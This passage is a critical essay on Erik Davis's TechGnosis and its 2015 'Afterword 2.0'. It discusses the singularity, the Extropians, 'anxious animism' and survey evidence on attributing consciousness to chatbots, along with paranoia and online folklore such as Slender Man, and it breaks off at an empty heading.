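# Erik Davis's 2015 afterword to "TechGnosis": networked culture, myth and the singularity

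## The book, its three editions and the idea of the singularity

*TechGnosis: Myth, Magic, and Mysticism in the Age of Information* is a history of the religious and magical ideas that people have attached to communication technology, from writing and the telegraph to the internet. The American critic Erik Davis published it in 1998. He added an afterword to each of two reissues, in 2004 and 2015, and called the later one "Afterword 2.0".

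Davis was born in 1967 and came to the subject as a journalist, writing for the Village Voice and Wired. At Yale he had written his senior thesis on Philip K. Dick, the science fiction novelist whose characters repeatedly discover that their world is fake. In an interview, Christopher's *Erik Davis*, he said that reading Dick alongside media theory led him to look for links between mysticism and machines. His *CV* lists a doctorate in religion from Rice University, completed in 2015, the year of the second reissue.

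### Gnosis and techgnosis

In ancient Gnostic religion, gnosis is direct saving knowledge that frees the spirit from a false or fallen world. Many Gnostics held that a lesser god, the demiurge, had made the material world, and that a spark of the true God lay asleep in the human body until a call from outside woke it. The book grew out of Davis's essay *Techgnosis* (1993), which distinguishes two kinds of gnosis in the Hermetic writings, a related body of texts from late antiquity. "Optimist" gnosis treats the world as a map of divine revelation, so that whoever holds the whole map in mind can rise to God. "Pessimist" gnosis treats the world as a trap. Computers can encourage both the optimist's wish to know everything and the pessimist's wish to escape.

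Davis coined the word "techgnosis" for the spiritual hopes, fears and fantasies that attach to technology, above all to information technology. World Wide Words' *Techgnosis* dates the word to 1994, when Davis's essay *Techgnosis* (Davis, 1994) appeared in the book collection *Flame Wars*. The essay had been due in a journal the previous autumn. World Wide Words also reprints a narrower definition from the Guardian of December 1998, which describes techgnosis as an information-age update of Gnosticism, with its flash of illumination and its escape from the body. This narrower sense depends on the premise that, as Davis put it, "we are really information instead of bodies or souls". If so, the information might leave the body behind, as the Gnostic's spark did.

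### What Davis argued in 1998

In September 2000 Davis answered questions for about two weeks on the WELL, an early online community. Castellani's *Erik Davis* (2000) opens with the exchange in which he was asked for the central thesis of *TechGnosis*. He first objected that the book was a network of themes, but then argued that technology has not driven out the "arational" kinds of thought that go with myth, magic and religion. He said that people lived with technology long before they lived with rationalism, and that each new medium opens a space onto which they project hopes and fears, often religious ones.

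His best historical case is the telegraph. Spiritualism, the nineteenth-century movement that believed the dead send messages to the living, spread in the same decades as Morse's wires. If an invisible current could carry words from a distant city, a similar channel might carry them from the next world. Spiritualists drew this comparison themselves when they called their practice a "celestial telegraph". Their leading periodical was *The Spiritual Telegraph*, as Reynolds (2017) notes in *techgnosis*, a Guardian review from the time of the book's publication that he later reposted.

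Another of Davis's examples is the art of memory. Orators in antiquity learned long speeches by imagining a large building, placing a striking image in each room, and then walking through it in their minds to collect the images in order. Renaissance magicians made the technique more elaborate. Giordano Bruno combined it with the wheels of the medieval philosopher Ramon Lull. These had letters on their rims for nine attributes of God, and turning them produced endless combinations of concepts. Davis compared these imagined palaces to cyberspace as the novelist William Gibson had described it, a city of light in which thieves fly through stored data. Reynolds credits Davis with tracing modern data architectures to the palaces, but he claimed less in the 1993 essay, where he set aside "lines of influence" and offered "a network of resonances". The telegraph supports his thesis better, because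 the believers in that case left a record of what they had borrowed.

In *Haunted Media* (2000), the media historian Jeffrey Sconce argued that historians must show how mystical fantasies change, because those who show only that the fantasies keep returning have merely assumed a timeless structure in the mind. Davis was reading Sconce during the WELL conversation and conceded the point, though he said he believed in a deep structure more than Sconce did. He gave his own example of a change, from Spiritualists who hoped to reach the dead by wire to people who fear that phones and power lines are damaging their bodies.

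### The singularity from Vinge to Kurzweil

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known early form at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. In the text reprinted as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought computers might become conscious and superhuman, large networks might wake up together with their users, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain. He called the event a singularity because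 a mind greater than its makers could build a still greater one, and faster, so human models of the future would stop working at that point. He asked whether the event could be avoided and, if not, whether people could steer it so as to survive.

A slightly altered version ran that winter in the Whole Earth Review, a magazine of the Californian counterculture that Davis was covering. Davis already knew Vinge's fiction. One of the three main examples in his 1993 essay is the world of Vinge's novella "True Names", where hackers experience a data network as a country of castles and spells.

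The inventor Ray Kurzweil later made the idea famous. Maisonneuve (2010) reported that his earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, did not mention the singularity and that it became central to his platform only after the turn of the millennium. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Extrapolating from this trend, he predicted machines with human-level intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when people would have merged with machines vastly more capable than any brain. He promised that the singularity would fulfill the human era rather than end it, as Vinge had feared. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on Kurzweil, quotes his prediction in the book that people would "live as long as we want". It also cites his 2009 forecast that by 2024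 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, which does not seem to have happened.

The singularity's religious overtones also struck people well outside Davis's circle. Doctorow, the novelist who interviewed Kurzweil for Asimov's magazine, opened *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device* by saying he could not tell whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. In December 2012 Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering.

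### Extropians, uploading and the Omega Point

Davis had written about these ideas before Kurzweil took up the word "singularity". His main example was the Extropians, a group centered in California who took their name from "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy. They were the most visible group within transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Their interests included smart drugs, life extension and mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer.

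Davis discusses the Extropians in the chapter "The Spiritual Cyborg". A detailed reader's review, *TechGnosis* (2013), describes him comparing them over several pages with Gnostics and Platonists, and then with G. I. Gurdjieff, a spiritual teacher who died in 1949. Gurdjieff's pupils set out to reprogram themselves for spiritual ends, and the Extropians for material ones. In *Techgnosis Afterword*, Davis (2015) calls this the book's most important chapter and summarizes its argument that some techgnostics take the bleakest scientific picture of human beings, as robots run by DNA, and turn it to mystical use. They can do this because a robot can be given a new program. Uploading follows the same logic. The materialist gives up the soul, redefines the self as a pattern of information, and so recovers a life after death. In the book, Davis calls this "the ancient dream of slipping the incorporeal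 spark of the self" past death.

Max More, the Extropians' leading thinker, rejected the book's charge of "technological perfectionism" in *Transhumanists vs. Mysterians on The Posthuman Condition* (2000), a reply to a magazine column by Davis. He wrote that paradise and perfection belong to religion, while Extropians expect continual improvement with no final state. He has a point about perfection, but his own list of aims includes life without a fixed end and the abolition of infirmity. These are close to the standing desires of gnostics that Reilly (1999) lists in *The Long View*, a review of the book for First Things: freedom from matter, personal autonomy and some kind of immortality. The likeness therefore holds, but it has no bearing on whether uploading would work, and Davis did not claim that it did. In Crawford's *TechGnosis*, an interview published in April 1999, he said he cared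 more about how a curious belief system works than about criticizing it.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit paleontologist who died in 1955, supplied a grander version of the story. He thought that evolution produces more complex matter and, with it, more consciousness. In his account, human minds, joined by language and then by radio, television and computers, form a thinking layer around the planet, the "noosphere". This layer tightens until all minds converge at the "Omega Point", where matter passes into spirit and Christ is revealed. Cabinet (2017) places *TechGnosis* within a 1990s revival of interest in Teilhard, when Wired also presented him as a prophet of the internet.

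Davis treated Teilhard in the chapter "Third Mind from the Sun" and reworked the passage ten years later as *The Omega Network* (Davis, 2008). The reworked version says that the Omega Point "clearly foreshadows" the singularity, and that the singularity resembles older theological accounts of the end of history. Davis grants that there are technical reasons to expect some such convergence, but doubts that it would feel like communion. He suggests that, to most people, the loss of privacy in a tightening network may look more like an identity crisis. It is uncertain how much of this dates from 1998, since he updated the text. However, Reilly was already connecting Teilhard with a coming "Singularity" in a May 1999 review of the first edition, so a reader could find the theme there even if the word was Reilly's own. Reilly adds that Teilhard doubted whether artificial intelligence was possible.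 The Omega Point is a convergence of human minds, which makes it a less direct precursor of Vinge's superhuman computer than the resemblance suggests.

### Was the book utopian?

The 1998 book's angels, alchemists and immortal software make it easy to read as mystical and utopian, and some early readers did roughly that. Publishers Weekly's *Techgnosis* (1998) asked whether people would soon upload their minds and souls into androids and answered on Davis's behalf: "Why not". Reynolds thought that Davis "tends to look on the bright side", but added that he was too sharp to ignore technology's potential for control and cataclysm. The harshest review, in the Long Island paper Newsday, complained of the smell of the bong.

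Davis's own statements from those years point the other way. In an October 1998 interview, Sirius's *The god of the information age is a trickster*, he distanced himself from both the techno-utopians with their New Jerusalem and the neo-Luddites with their Frankenstein monsters. He saw technology as a trickster like Hermes, the Greek god of messages, that "constantly hoodwinks us with unintended consequences". Reilly found no promise of a happy outcome in the book, and More, who wanted a happy outcome, took Davis for an opponent. In a blurb on Penguin Random House's *TechGnosis* page, the anarchist writer Hakim Bey warns people to read Davis before signing up to download their consciousness. In a passage reproduced in *It's the same with all these authors*, Davis prefers Dick's "authentic human" to "the juvenile glee of the posthumans", although that wording may come from the revised 2015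 text.

Readers could disagree so widely because Davis had chosen to let believers speak in their own terms. He admitted on the WELL that the book frustrated people who wanted to know where he stood.

The question came up again when the Irish novelist Rob Doyle (2023) wrote in UnHerd that the book had lasted partly because it was "never fully taken in by" the techno-utopianism of the nineties. Davis (2023), in *Techgnostic Times*, was delighted, but overstated the compliment as saying that he had never been a party to that utopianism at all. He then partly retracted this: "I sipped the Kool-Aid, but did not quaff." Doyle's weaker wording fits the early evidence better. Davis's sympathies can fairly be called mystical, but "utopian" describes some of the people he wrote about far better than it describes him.

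### Three editions

Harmony Books published the first edition in 1998. The London house Serpent's Tail reissued it in 2004 with an afterword. Neural's *TechGnosis*, a catalogue entry for a British copy dated 2005, lists the afterword's title as "Beyond the boom". The 2013 reader's review, which covers the Serpent's Tail edition, ends with Davis's remarks on the dot-com crash and September 11, 2001. Davis must have written these after 1998, most likely for the afterword. According to the reviewer, he says that new media open "a crack in social reality", but the excitement fades and business as usual fills the gap. He also says that after the attacks, the utopian wave of the nineties gave way to a trough of paranoia and control.

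North Atlantic Books' page for *TechGnosis* dates the next edition to March 17, 2015. It has a foreword by Eugene Thacker, a philosopher who writes on horror and media, a "Note to the Reader", the eleven original chapters, which Davis revised, and both afterwords. In 2023 Davis said he had cut slang and obscure nineties references. He had also changed the book's sense of time, because he wrote the original in what he called "the shadow of millennium" and that date had passed. He did not try to cover iPhones or social media. Because of these revisions, a quotation from the 2015 text needs to be checked against the first edition before it is used as evidence of what Davis thought in 1998.

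Davis left new developments to Afterword 2.0, which does not name the singularity, Kurzweil or Google. It first takes up the Internet of things, the spread of cheap sensors and chips into everyday objects. By 2015, many readers would have ranked the singularity high among the new developments. Kurzweil had been at Google for more than two years, and the endorsements Davis posted on his own site that February (Davis, 2015, *Techgnosis*) encouraged readers to expect the topic. The media critic Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the book put "today's obsession with the singularity" into perspective, and the television host Jason Silva praised Davis for exploring the singularity.

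## Living devices, paranoia and fictions that become real

The central contrast in Afterword 2.0 is between day and night. By day, as Davis describes it, public and professional life runs on efficiency, productivity, self-interest and the assumption that science can reduce every phenomenon to something simpler. By night, the same media and machines stir up alternate realities, dread, lust and a sense of invisible agents who watch and control. He calls the two worlds "actually one matrix", meaning that a single system produces both.

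Davis also claims that myths do not "simply dissipate when we recognize their sway". For example, a person can trace their fear of being watched to old stories about demons and still draw the curtains. He considers even the hope of a life without myths to be a myth, and blames the Enlightenment for it.

Claims this broad are hard to test because almost any irrational episode involving a computer would seem to confirm them. They would be weakened, though, if strange ideas about technology faded once people learned how it worked. Davis supports these broad claims with arguments about devices, conspiracies and fictions, which are easier to test.

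### Anxious animism

Animism is the belief that things such as trees, rivers and stones have spirits or minds. Victorian anthropologists considered it the earliest form of religion, which Davis thinks was a mistake. He uses "anxious animism" to describe the uneasy sense that connected devices and algorithms are alive or have intentions.

In the 1990s, Davis writes, people imagined cyberspace as a separate place on the far side of the screen. The Internet of things erodes that separation because ordinary objects now compute and communicate. It comes with a promise that machines will satisfy desires instantly and take over the work. Davis thinks history shows that such a fantasy always has a shadow side, as in the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. He therefore predicts that people will understand algorithms either "as possessing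 a mind of their own" or as fronts for criminals and all-seeing controllers.

Davis presents this as the fulfilment of a prophecy by Philip K. Dick, who said in a 1972 speech, "The Android and the Human", that the engineered world was "beginning to possess what the primitive sees in his environment: animation". Dick thought the machines themselves were becoming more like living things, whereas Davis mostly predicts how people will see them.

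The difference matters because Davis concedes that some objects "are growing extraordinarily autonomous". A pedestrian who waits to see which way a delivery robot will turn is making a sensible guess, because the robot does pick its own route. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which people treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the quickest way to predict it. Chess players do this with chess programs and need not suppose that the program feels anything. Davis writes that people will have to "negotiate, anticipate, and dodge" the new devices, which they can do without believing in spirits.

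Suspecting that a device has hidden controllers is not animism either. Someone who thinks a doorbell camera passes its footage to the police holds a belief about a company and a police force, and that belief may be true. Davis points out that people will sometimes operate these devices remotely and that bystanders may not know it. Only part of his forecast is about animism proper, and that part comes true only if people credit machines with an inner life that the machines' behavior gives no good reason to assume.

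People treated objects as alive long before household devices were networked. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, the scholars of religion J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen recall the "ELIZA effect", the readiness to see a person in a machine, which is named after a conversational program of the 1960s. They also quote David Hume, who wrote in 1757 that people "find human faces in the moon, armies in the clouds". If the habit is as old and general as Hume thought, the Internet of things gives people new occasions for it but does not explain it, and Davis's claim that animism is "returning" wrongly implies that it had gone away.

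### Minds attributed to chatbots

The most useful evidence on the forecast concerns chatbots, which Davis did not mention in 2015. People reach them through a screen, where he said the digital otherworld used to be, and they don't need sensors in the walls. If people find minds in them, the more likely cause is their fluent language.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view on the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure or pain. Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI system had it at various dates. The median estimate for the time of the survey was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, about 16% and 12%, because a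 minority thought it fairly likely. The public's median rose to 30% for 2034.

The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reports on another study, in which two-thirds of respondents thought that tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. That result conflicts with the median of 5% less than it seems to, because "some degree" includes everyone who does not rule consciousness out, and a median of 5% means that at least half of the public sample did not rule it out.

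A larger international project found a figure in between. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on seven rounds of questions in 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 36.3% had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". The organization summarizes this as one person in three believing that their AI might be conscious. That overstates the result, because the figure includes people who only felt understood by a chatbot, which is a much more common thing to admit to. The percentage may also rest on far fewer than 6,000 answers, since the three rounds whose sizes the organization gives separately had about a thousand participants each.

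Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that could lead someone to say that a chatbot is conscious. The person may be giving the answer that seems expected, showing loyalty to an online community, playing along as one does with a cartoon character, or adopting a cautious working assumption. Other attitudes are beliefs of varying strength, with delusions at the extreme. Someone who is playing along may believe that the chatbot is not conscious. Studies so far have relied on self-reports, which do not separate these cases well.

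*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an economic game in which participants could earn more by "harming" an AI that expressed sentience. Their average rating of its sentience rose only from 9.5 to 15.1, and they tended to think the AI was pretending. The paper concludes that most laypeople do not think current AI is sentient in any morally meaningful way.

Anxious animism, then, has not become a settled belief for most people. The forecast was more accurate about passing impressions, which even people with no mystical leanings can have. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, a famous critic of religion, suggested that the chatbot Claude may be conscious.

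Individual cases show more clearly how an impression becomes a belief. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* (Treasure, 2025) collects AI-related spiritual beliefs from Reddit, YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, and draws on a conversation with a British man given the pseudonym William. Treasure chose cases without signs of paranoia or delusion, although the press often calls such beliefs "AI psychosis". Treasure attributes them to "virtual thinking", a kind of magical thinking in which people expect the physical and spiritual worlds to behave like software. Recommendation systems encourage it because they predict users' wishes so well that they seem to read minds.

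William became interested in spirituality when YouTube recommended a video about near-death experiences. He watched it, the site recommended more, and he took the repetition as a sign that he should follow a spiritual path. Later, an advertisement for a holiday destination struck him as another sign. His employer refused him unpaid leave, so he quit his job and went. Nothing spiritually significant happened there, and when Treasure met him he was watching his phone for further instructions. His story is a good illustration of day and night as one matrix, because the system recommended videos based on his viewing history, as its engineers intended, and he experienced the recommendations as a calling.

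In another of Treasure's cases, by contrast, the person gave up the myth as soon as they recognized it. A Reddit user craved a particular hot sauce while cooking, saw an Instagram advertisement for it moments later, and asked whether advertising was mind reading. When someone explained how marketers could have inferred the craving from past purchases, the user replied, "Totally. That makes sense." Treasure doesn't report how often people end up like William and how often like the cook, so the study shows that anxious animism exists but not that it is common. William's version was also not very anxious, since he trusted the force behind the screen.

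### Paranoia and the map of hidden powers

Davis calls paranoia "one side of this new animism". He describes a world full of feedback loops in which algorithms, behavioral economics, state and corporate surveillance, and the agendas of the very rich all push people around. Nobody can know all the details of these operations, so anyone who tries to map them beneath the official surface must connect fragments through imagination, which works by association. The resulting maps range from plausible to dreamlike, and he finds the dreamlike ones "effectively indistinguishable from the religious or occult imagination". He sums up where this leads as "JFK = UFO". He concludes that paranoia will remain an attractive and "arguably rational" option.

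The feeling of being worked on is widespread. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report that 22% of American users of large language models have felt manipulated while using them. In the same month, May 2026, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes for *The Rise of AI Companions*. From a list of things that AI ever seems to do, 27% chose "want to keep you talking with it", and 15% said it made them feel less in touch with reality. Respondents who chose the first answer may be ascribing a desire to the software, or they may be drawing a reasonable inference about a company that profits from attention. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish animism from reasonable suspicion, and very often Davis's argument doesn't either.

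The weak point in Davis's argument is the step from ignorance to imagination. Investigators who lack information can leave the gap open, or make a guess and look for documents that would refute it. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, which Davis mentions, rested on the agency's own files and needed no occult speculation. Davis's premise that nobody can know the hidden agendas also weakens the case for paranoia. It justifies general wariness, but the less anyone can know, the less reason there is to trust a detailed chart of who controls whom.

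Afterword 2.0 calls paranoia arguably rational, so it needs a way to tell true conspiracies from false ones, but it doesn't offer one. The philosopher Brian Keeley proposed a test in 1999. When evidence for a plot fails to appear, believers have to assume that more people and institutions are part of the cover-up. The theory becomes less justified as this continues, because believing it eventually requires distrusting nearly every source of knowledge. The test is a matter of degree, and a real conspiracy may look weak early on, but it does separate Snowden's files from claims of secret messages in hip-hop hand signs.

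Davis came closer to a test of his own three months before the afterword appeared. In an interview with Thompson (2014), *The Vice Interview*, he objected that people use "conspiracy theory" as an insult against those who expose real and harmful plots, but added that a shadowy group can exist without having its "hand on the lever". He saw many manipulative groups at work, including corporations, intelligence agencies, pranksters and "transhumanist technologists", each with its own plan for the future. On this account, anyone who looks for conspiracy will find it everywhere, but will not find a single group directing events. The afterword would have been stronger if it had included this useful correction to the paranoid style.

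The same interview contains a good example of a suspicion that sounds paranoid but turned out to be true. Asked how the trickster, his old emblem of unintended consequences, shows up on Facebook, Davis said that people saw the site as a free way to keep in touch and never expected it to manipulate their news feeds to study their emotions. Facebook had done so for a week in January 2012, when it secretly changed the balance of positive and negative posts shown to about 689,000 users. The public learned of the experiment in 2014 because researchers published the results in a scientific journal. The measured effect on what users wrote was tiny.

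Davis looks most perceptive on the drift towards the arcane, which he blamed partly on the "self-reinforcing conditions of the Internet". Chatbots can now add to it. In KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, the Rolling Stone reporter Miles Klee describes an influencer who asks a chatbot about the Akashic Records, a supposed archive of everything that has ever happened, and receives a history of wars in heaven. Klee remarks that conspiracy theorists used to have to work out such things for themselves. He also tells of a man who turned to a chatbot with philosophical questions and came to believe that he could save the universe. When the man last met his estranged wife, he made her switch off her phone because he feared that nefarious forces were spying on him.

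Stories like this reach the public through families and journalists, and they don't show how common such breakdowns are. In the Collective Intelligence Project's index, which measured a milder effect, 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI and 4.8% felt less certain. These figures are also self-reported, and greater certainty isn't a problem if the belief is true.

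### Slender Man

Davis starts from the idea that people experience the world through stories, rituals and roles, so human reality always has an "as if" quality. He argues that the faculty that makes fictions also helps to organize social life, including belief, though he does not reduce religions to fictions. Fans of fantasy and horror can approach magic and cosmic evil safely because they have the cover story that it is all just entertainment. Online, however, thousands of people can add to the same invention and refer to each other's contributions, making it more solid until it works like folklore.

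Davis's main example is Slender Man, a faceless, unnaturally tall figure in a black suit who first appeared in 2009 in doctored photographs on the comedy site Something Awful. He spread through "creepypasta", horror stories that people copy from site to site, and through videos and costumes. In the spring of 2014, two twelve-year-old girls in Wisconsin stabbed a classmate in the woods to please him. The victim survived. Davis writes that Slender Man had "stepped from cyberspace into the real" and that the girls' possible mental instability "is not really the point here".

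The courts, which ruled more than two years after Davis wrote the afterword, treated the girls' mental state as central. In September 2017 a jury found one of them not criminally responsible because of mental disease or defect, after her lawyers argued that she had come to share her friend's delusion. A judge committed her to psychiatric care for 25 years. Doctors had diagnosed the other girl with schizophrenia. She pleaded guilty under an agreement that she too was not criminally responsible, and in February 2018 a judge committed her for 40 years.

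The story is still relevant despite these findings. Delusions take their content from the surrounding culture, which in this case was a website. A belief that passed from one friend to another with the help of shared online material is also closer to folklore than a solitary hallucination would be. But an enormous audience encountered Slender Man and hurt nobody, so much of the explanation must lie in whatever distinguished these two girls. Davis cannot set their mental state aside while offering the stabbing as the moment when a fiction became real, though he could if he wanted only to show how fast a fiction can spread.

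In the Vice interview, Davis had said that Slender Man "has a real force" and defined a god as "a fiction that everyone believes in". Slender Man falls well short of that definition. Davis's other comparison, with Sherlock Holmes, fits better. Holmes has more reality than an ordinary fictional detective because so many people share him as a reference, though hardly any of them think he existed. Shared reference and literal belief are different kinds of force, and Davis blurs them by using "real" for both.

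The afterword's gentler examples, Otherkin and tulpamancers, support Davis's argument better. Otherkin identify as partly or wholly nonhuman, and tulpamancers cultivate an imagined companion until it seems to act independently. People in both groups knowingly use borrowed fictions to produce unusual experiences.

A later and closer example is "Leilan", a glitch token that users of OpenAI's language models came across in 2023. Glitch tokens are strings of characters that make a model respond in strange ways, and the outputs for this one often portrayed a moon goddess or mother goddess. According to Treasure, a group called the Order of the Vermillion Star launched on the newsletter site Substack in 2024 to worship her. The group describes itself as "visionary fiction" but insists that the wonder and awe it points to are "very real". That is almost exactly the attitude Davis had described,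 with fiction as a cover story for devotion. Treasure admits that it is hard to know how seriously to take the devotees, or whether all of them exist.

### Media as portals

Davis borrows a theory of such encounters from Eugene Thacker, who wrote the foreword to the 2015 edition. In Thacker's account, ordinary communication connects distant places within one reality, as a video call to New Caledonia does, while a medium in supernatural horror connects different orders of reality. Examples include the cursed videotape in the Japanese film *Ringu* and the machine in H. P. Lovecraft's story "From Beyond", which makes visible the creatures that already swarm around everyone. These devices are haunted because they work "too well", and what looks like static or a fault is another world coming through.

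Davis applies Thacker's idea about fiction to people who photograph angels, ghosts and the Virgin Mary. Some of these photographers have learned to read lens flares and floating orbs as marks of a presence, even though the spread of cameras and photo editing might have been expected to discredit such images. Davis does not dispute the optical explanation for orbs, which are usually dust lit by the flash. He leaves open whether the photographers are projecting patterns onto noise or picking up "living traces" of something. His neutrality suits a study of experience but weakens his argument, because the two readings are not equally well supported. His observation that better equipment has not ended ghost photography does not depend on this neutrality.

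Treasure found the same habit among users of phones and chatbots. William took it as a message when his phone stopped working at a certain time or on a certain page. When Microsoft shut down "Sydney", the emotional and quarrelsome persona of its Bing chatbot, some people speculated that she lived on in other models trained on her published conversations. At least one user tried to reach her ghost through Bing. Text that a chatbot produces can end up in the training data of later systems and affect how they write, but that is no reason to think that anyone was there to survive the shutdown.

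## Self-transformation, Silicon Valley and the missing singularity

Davis does not mention the singularity, Ray Kurzweil or Google in Afterword 2.0. The closest he comes to Google is YouTube, which the company owned. He lists YouTube with torrents and TiVo as signs that network television has lost its dominance.

Davis mentions predicted ends of history in one sentence, about the 1990s. He writes that the signals he had picked up in those years pointed forward to Teilhard's "apocalyptic Omega Point" and to "McKenna's jungle Eschaton", but also back to the first toolmakers of the Paleolithic. Terence McKenna, a writer on psychedelics, expected history to speed up until it reached a climax in December 2012, and "eschaton" is a theological term for the end of things. Davis went back into history and says nothing more about either endpoint. He adapts a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan to describe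 the future that the Internet of things promises, in which "machines of love and grace" watch over everyone. These machines willingly serve people but are not more intelligent than their makers.

Near the end of the afterword, Davis writes of "our increasingly posthuman existence" without defining "posthuman". He had explained the term nine years earlier in *Pharmacology and the Posthuman Phuture*, a talk at the Burning Man festival (Davis, 2006). There he put aside "the takeover of the machines", global warming and war to discuss how electronic media and psychiatric drugs were changing people's experience of themselves. He called this an apocalypse in the old sense of a revelation, not "a discrete moment in time when everything changes". If he still meant the same thing by "posthuman" in 2015, the word described a gradual change that had already begun, which is nearly the opposite of a singularity.

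Davis had long been more interested in how technology might change people than in machine consciousness. In 1998 he told Sirius that machine consciousness would stir up "fears, fantasies and polytheistic projections", but that biotechnology and genetic engineering would raise "the real questions". He later acknowledged that the book had not dwelt much on artificial intelligence. This emphasis is the most likely reason the afterword doesn't discuss the singularity. He can hardly have overlooked the subject, since he had complained about "transhumanist technologists" in an interview three months earlier.

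### Where the singularity does appear

Buyers of the 2015 edition saw the word "singularity" in endorsements by Douglas Rushkoff and Jason Silva. Rushkoff added that the book neither dismissed such hopes as "millenarian fantasy" nor ended up "worshipping at the altar of the eschaton". Davis's own *TechGnosis* page carried four endorsements, including these two, and Penguin Random House's page has fourteen, also including them. None of the others on either page uses the word.

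Rushkoff and Silva were both praising the whole book. Rushkoff's claim that it puts the singularity into perspective is modest, because a history of religious hopes can do that without discussing the singularity. Silva's claim that Davis explored the singularity needs more support. The chapter on Teilhard provides some, as does a prediction in organism.earth's *All quotes from Erik Davis* of "a cybernetic superhuman organism, possibly through the mediation of the Internet". But the collection gives no context, and Davis often paraphrased believers without separating their views from his own, so the quote is poor evidence of what he expected.

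Pridmore-Brown and Crockett (2017) reprinted the afterword in *The Digital Revolution*, a collection of fourteen essays from the Los Angeles Review of Books. They introduced it as a reflection on the urge to "gamify" life and on the "enchantment" that the internet makes possible, not as a response to the singularity. Their keywords for the volume include artificial intelligence and the uncanny valley but not the singularity. In *American TechGnosis*, published in The New Atlantis, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs recommended the afterword as "very much worth a read".

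### Brain science and visionary experience

Afterword 2.0 does contain an argument that bears on the singularity, and it starts from the brain. Davis calls the "human sensorium", meaning perception, feeling and thought together with the nervous system behind them, a more fundamental "weird media" than any haunted videotape. He thinks it has become the main target of technical manipulation and control. He argues that neuroscientists cannot dismiss uncanny experiences as they map the mind, because a complete theory of consciousness has to cover lucid dreams, near-death experiences, placebo healings and the other worlds that people visit on the psychedelic DMT.

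He is right about that, and researchers had acted on it long before 2015. Around 1980 the psychologist Stephen LaBerge had sleeping volunteers move their eyes in a prearranged pattern, which showed that they knew they were dreaming. In 2002 Olaf Blanke and his colleagues electrically stimulated part of an epilepsy patient's brain, and she reported looking down at herself in bed. Her experience was real, though nothing had left her body. Blanke took such events seriously "as experiential realities", as Davis asks scientists to do, and his work strengthened the kind of explanation that Davis finds too confident.

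Davis puts premonitions on the same list, but they are not only experiences, because anyone can check their accuracy against later events. He says "militant skeptics" hide serious parapsychology behind a smokescreen. But after the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments in 2011 that seemed to show people sensing the future, skeptical researchers repeated one of them three times and found no effect.

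### Are facts fabrications?

Davis then turns from experiences to the stories people build on them. He grants that religious visions and occult cosmologies are "stories and constructions", but argues that the supposed demands of "cold hard reality" are too, whether they take the form of reductive naturalism, economic pragmatism or arrogant skepticism. Many of today's dominant technological stories draw their authority from sociobiology or neuroscience, or from popular imitations of them. In his view, these stories serve either to give "the same old rational agent" a competitive advantage or to manipulate people for economic and social control.

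Davis extends the point to facts, which he calls "still human fabrications" but also "very special objects" that people must construct by careful and painstaking methods. Those methods distinguish a fact such as the boiling point of water from the Virgin Mary's face seen in a lens flare. His position resembles that of Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science whom he cites earlier in the afterword. Latour held that saying people constructed a fact does not discredit it, since well-constructed things are sturdier than badly constructed ones.

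The qualification answers only half of the objection. Davis says that facts take special work but doesn't say what that work achieves. People made the thermometer and chose its scale, but the person who reads it doesn't choose the number. Careful methods matter because they can produce a result that the person using them didn't want. Myths have no such procedure, and without that difference, calling the work "special" does little more than praise it.

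He is more convincing when he adds that facts are fabrications "especially" once people spread them through popular media or glue them into "more or less impervious worldviews". For example, it is a finding that genes influence behavior, but no experiment has established the worldview that human beings are therefore robots run by their genes and had better compete accordingly.

Davis had illustrated the difference in his Burning Man talk with his own anxiety. He could treat it as something he shared with his mother and grandmother and had to struggle to find meaning in, or as a chemical imbalance that a drug might correct. Each story gives him a different idea of who he is. A trial can test whether the drug works better than a placebo, whichever story he prefers.

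In the WELL conversation of 2000, recorded by Castellani, Davis called himself "kind of a productive relativist", more interested in what beliefs do to people than in whether they are true. This would be a bad theory of knowledge, but Davis used it as a working method, which is reasonable for a historian of religion. When he discussed qi, the life energy of Chinese tradition, he declined to say that it "exists", but predicted that most people who honestly go through the exercises will have experiences that roughly match what mystics report. That prediction could prove false. He also welcomed science's warnings about wish fulfillment, and told Castellani's forum that such skepticism "is part of my path". In these remarks, Davis showed more respect for evidence than the afterword's slogan about fabrication would suggest.

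### Anthropotechnics

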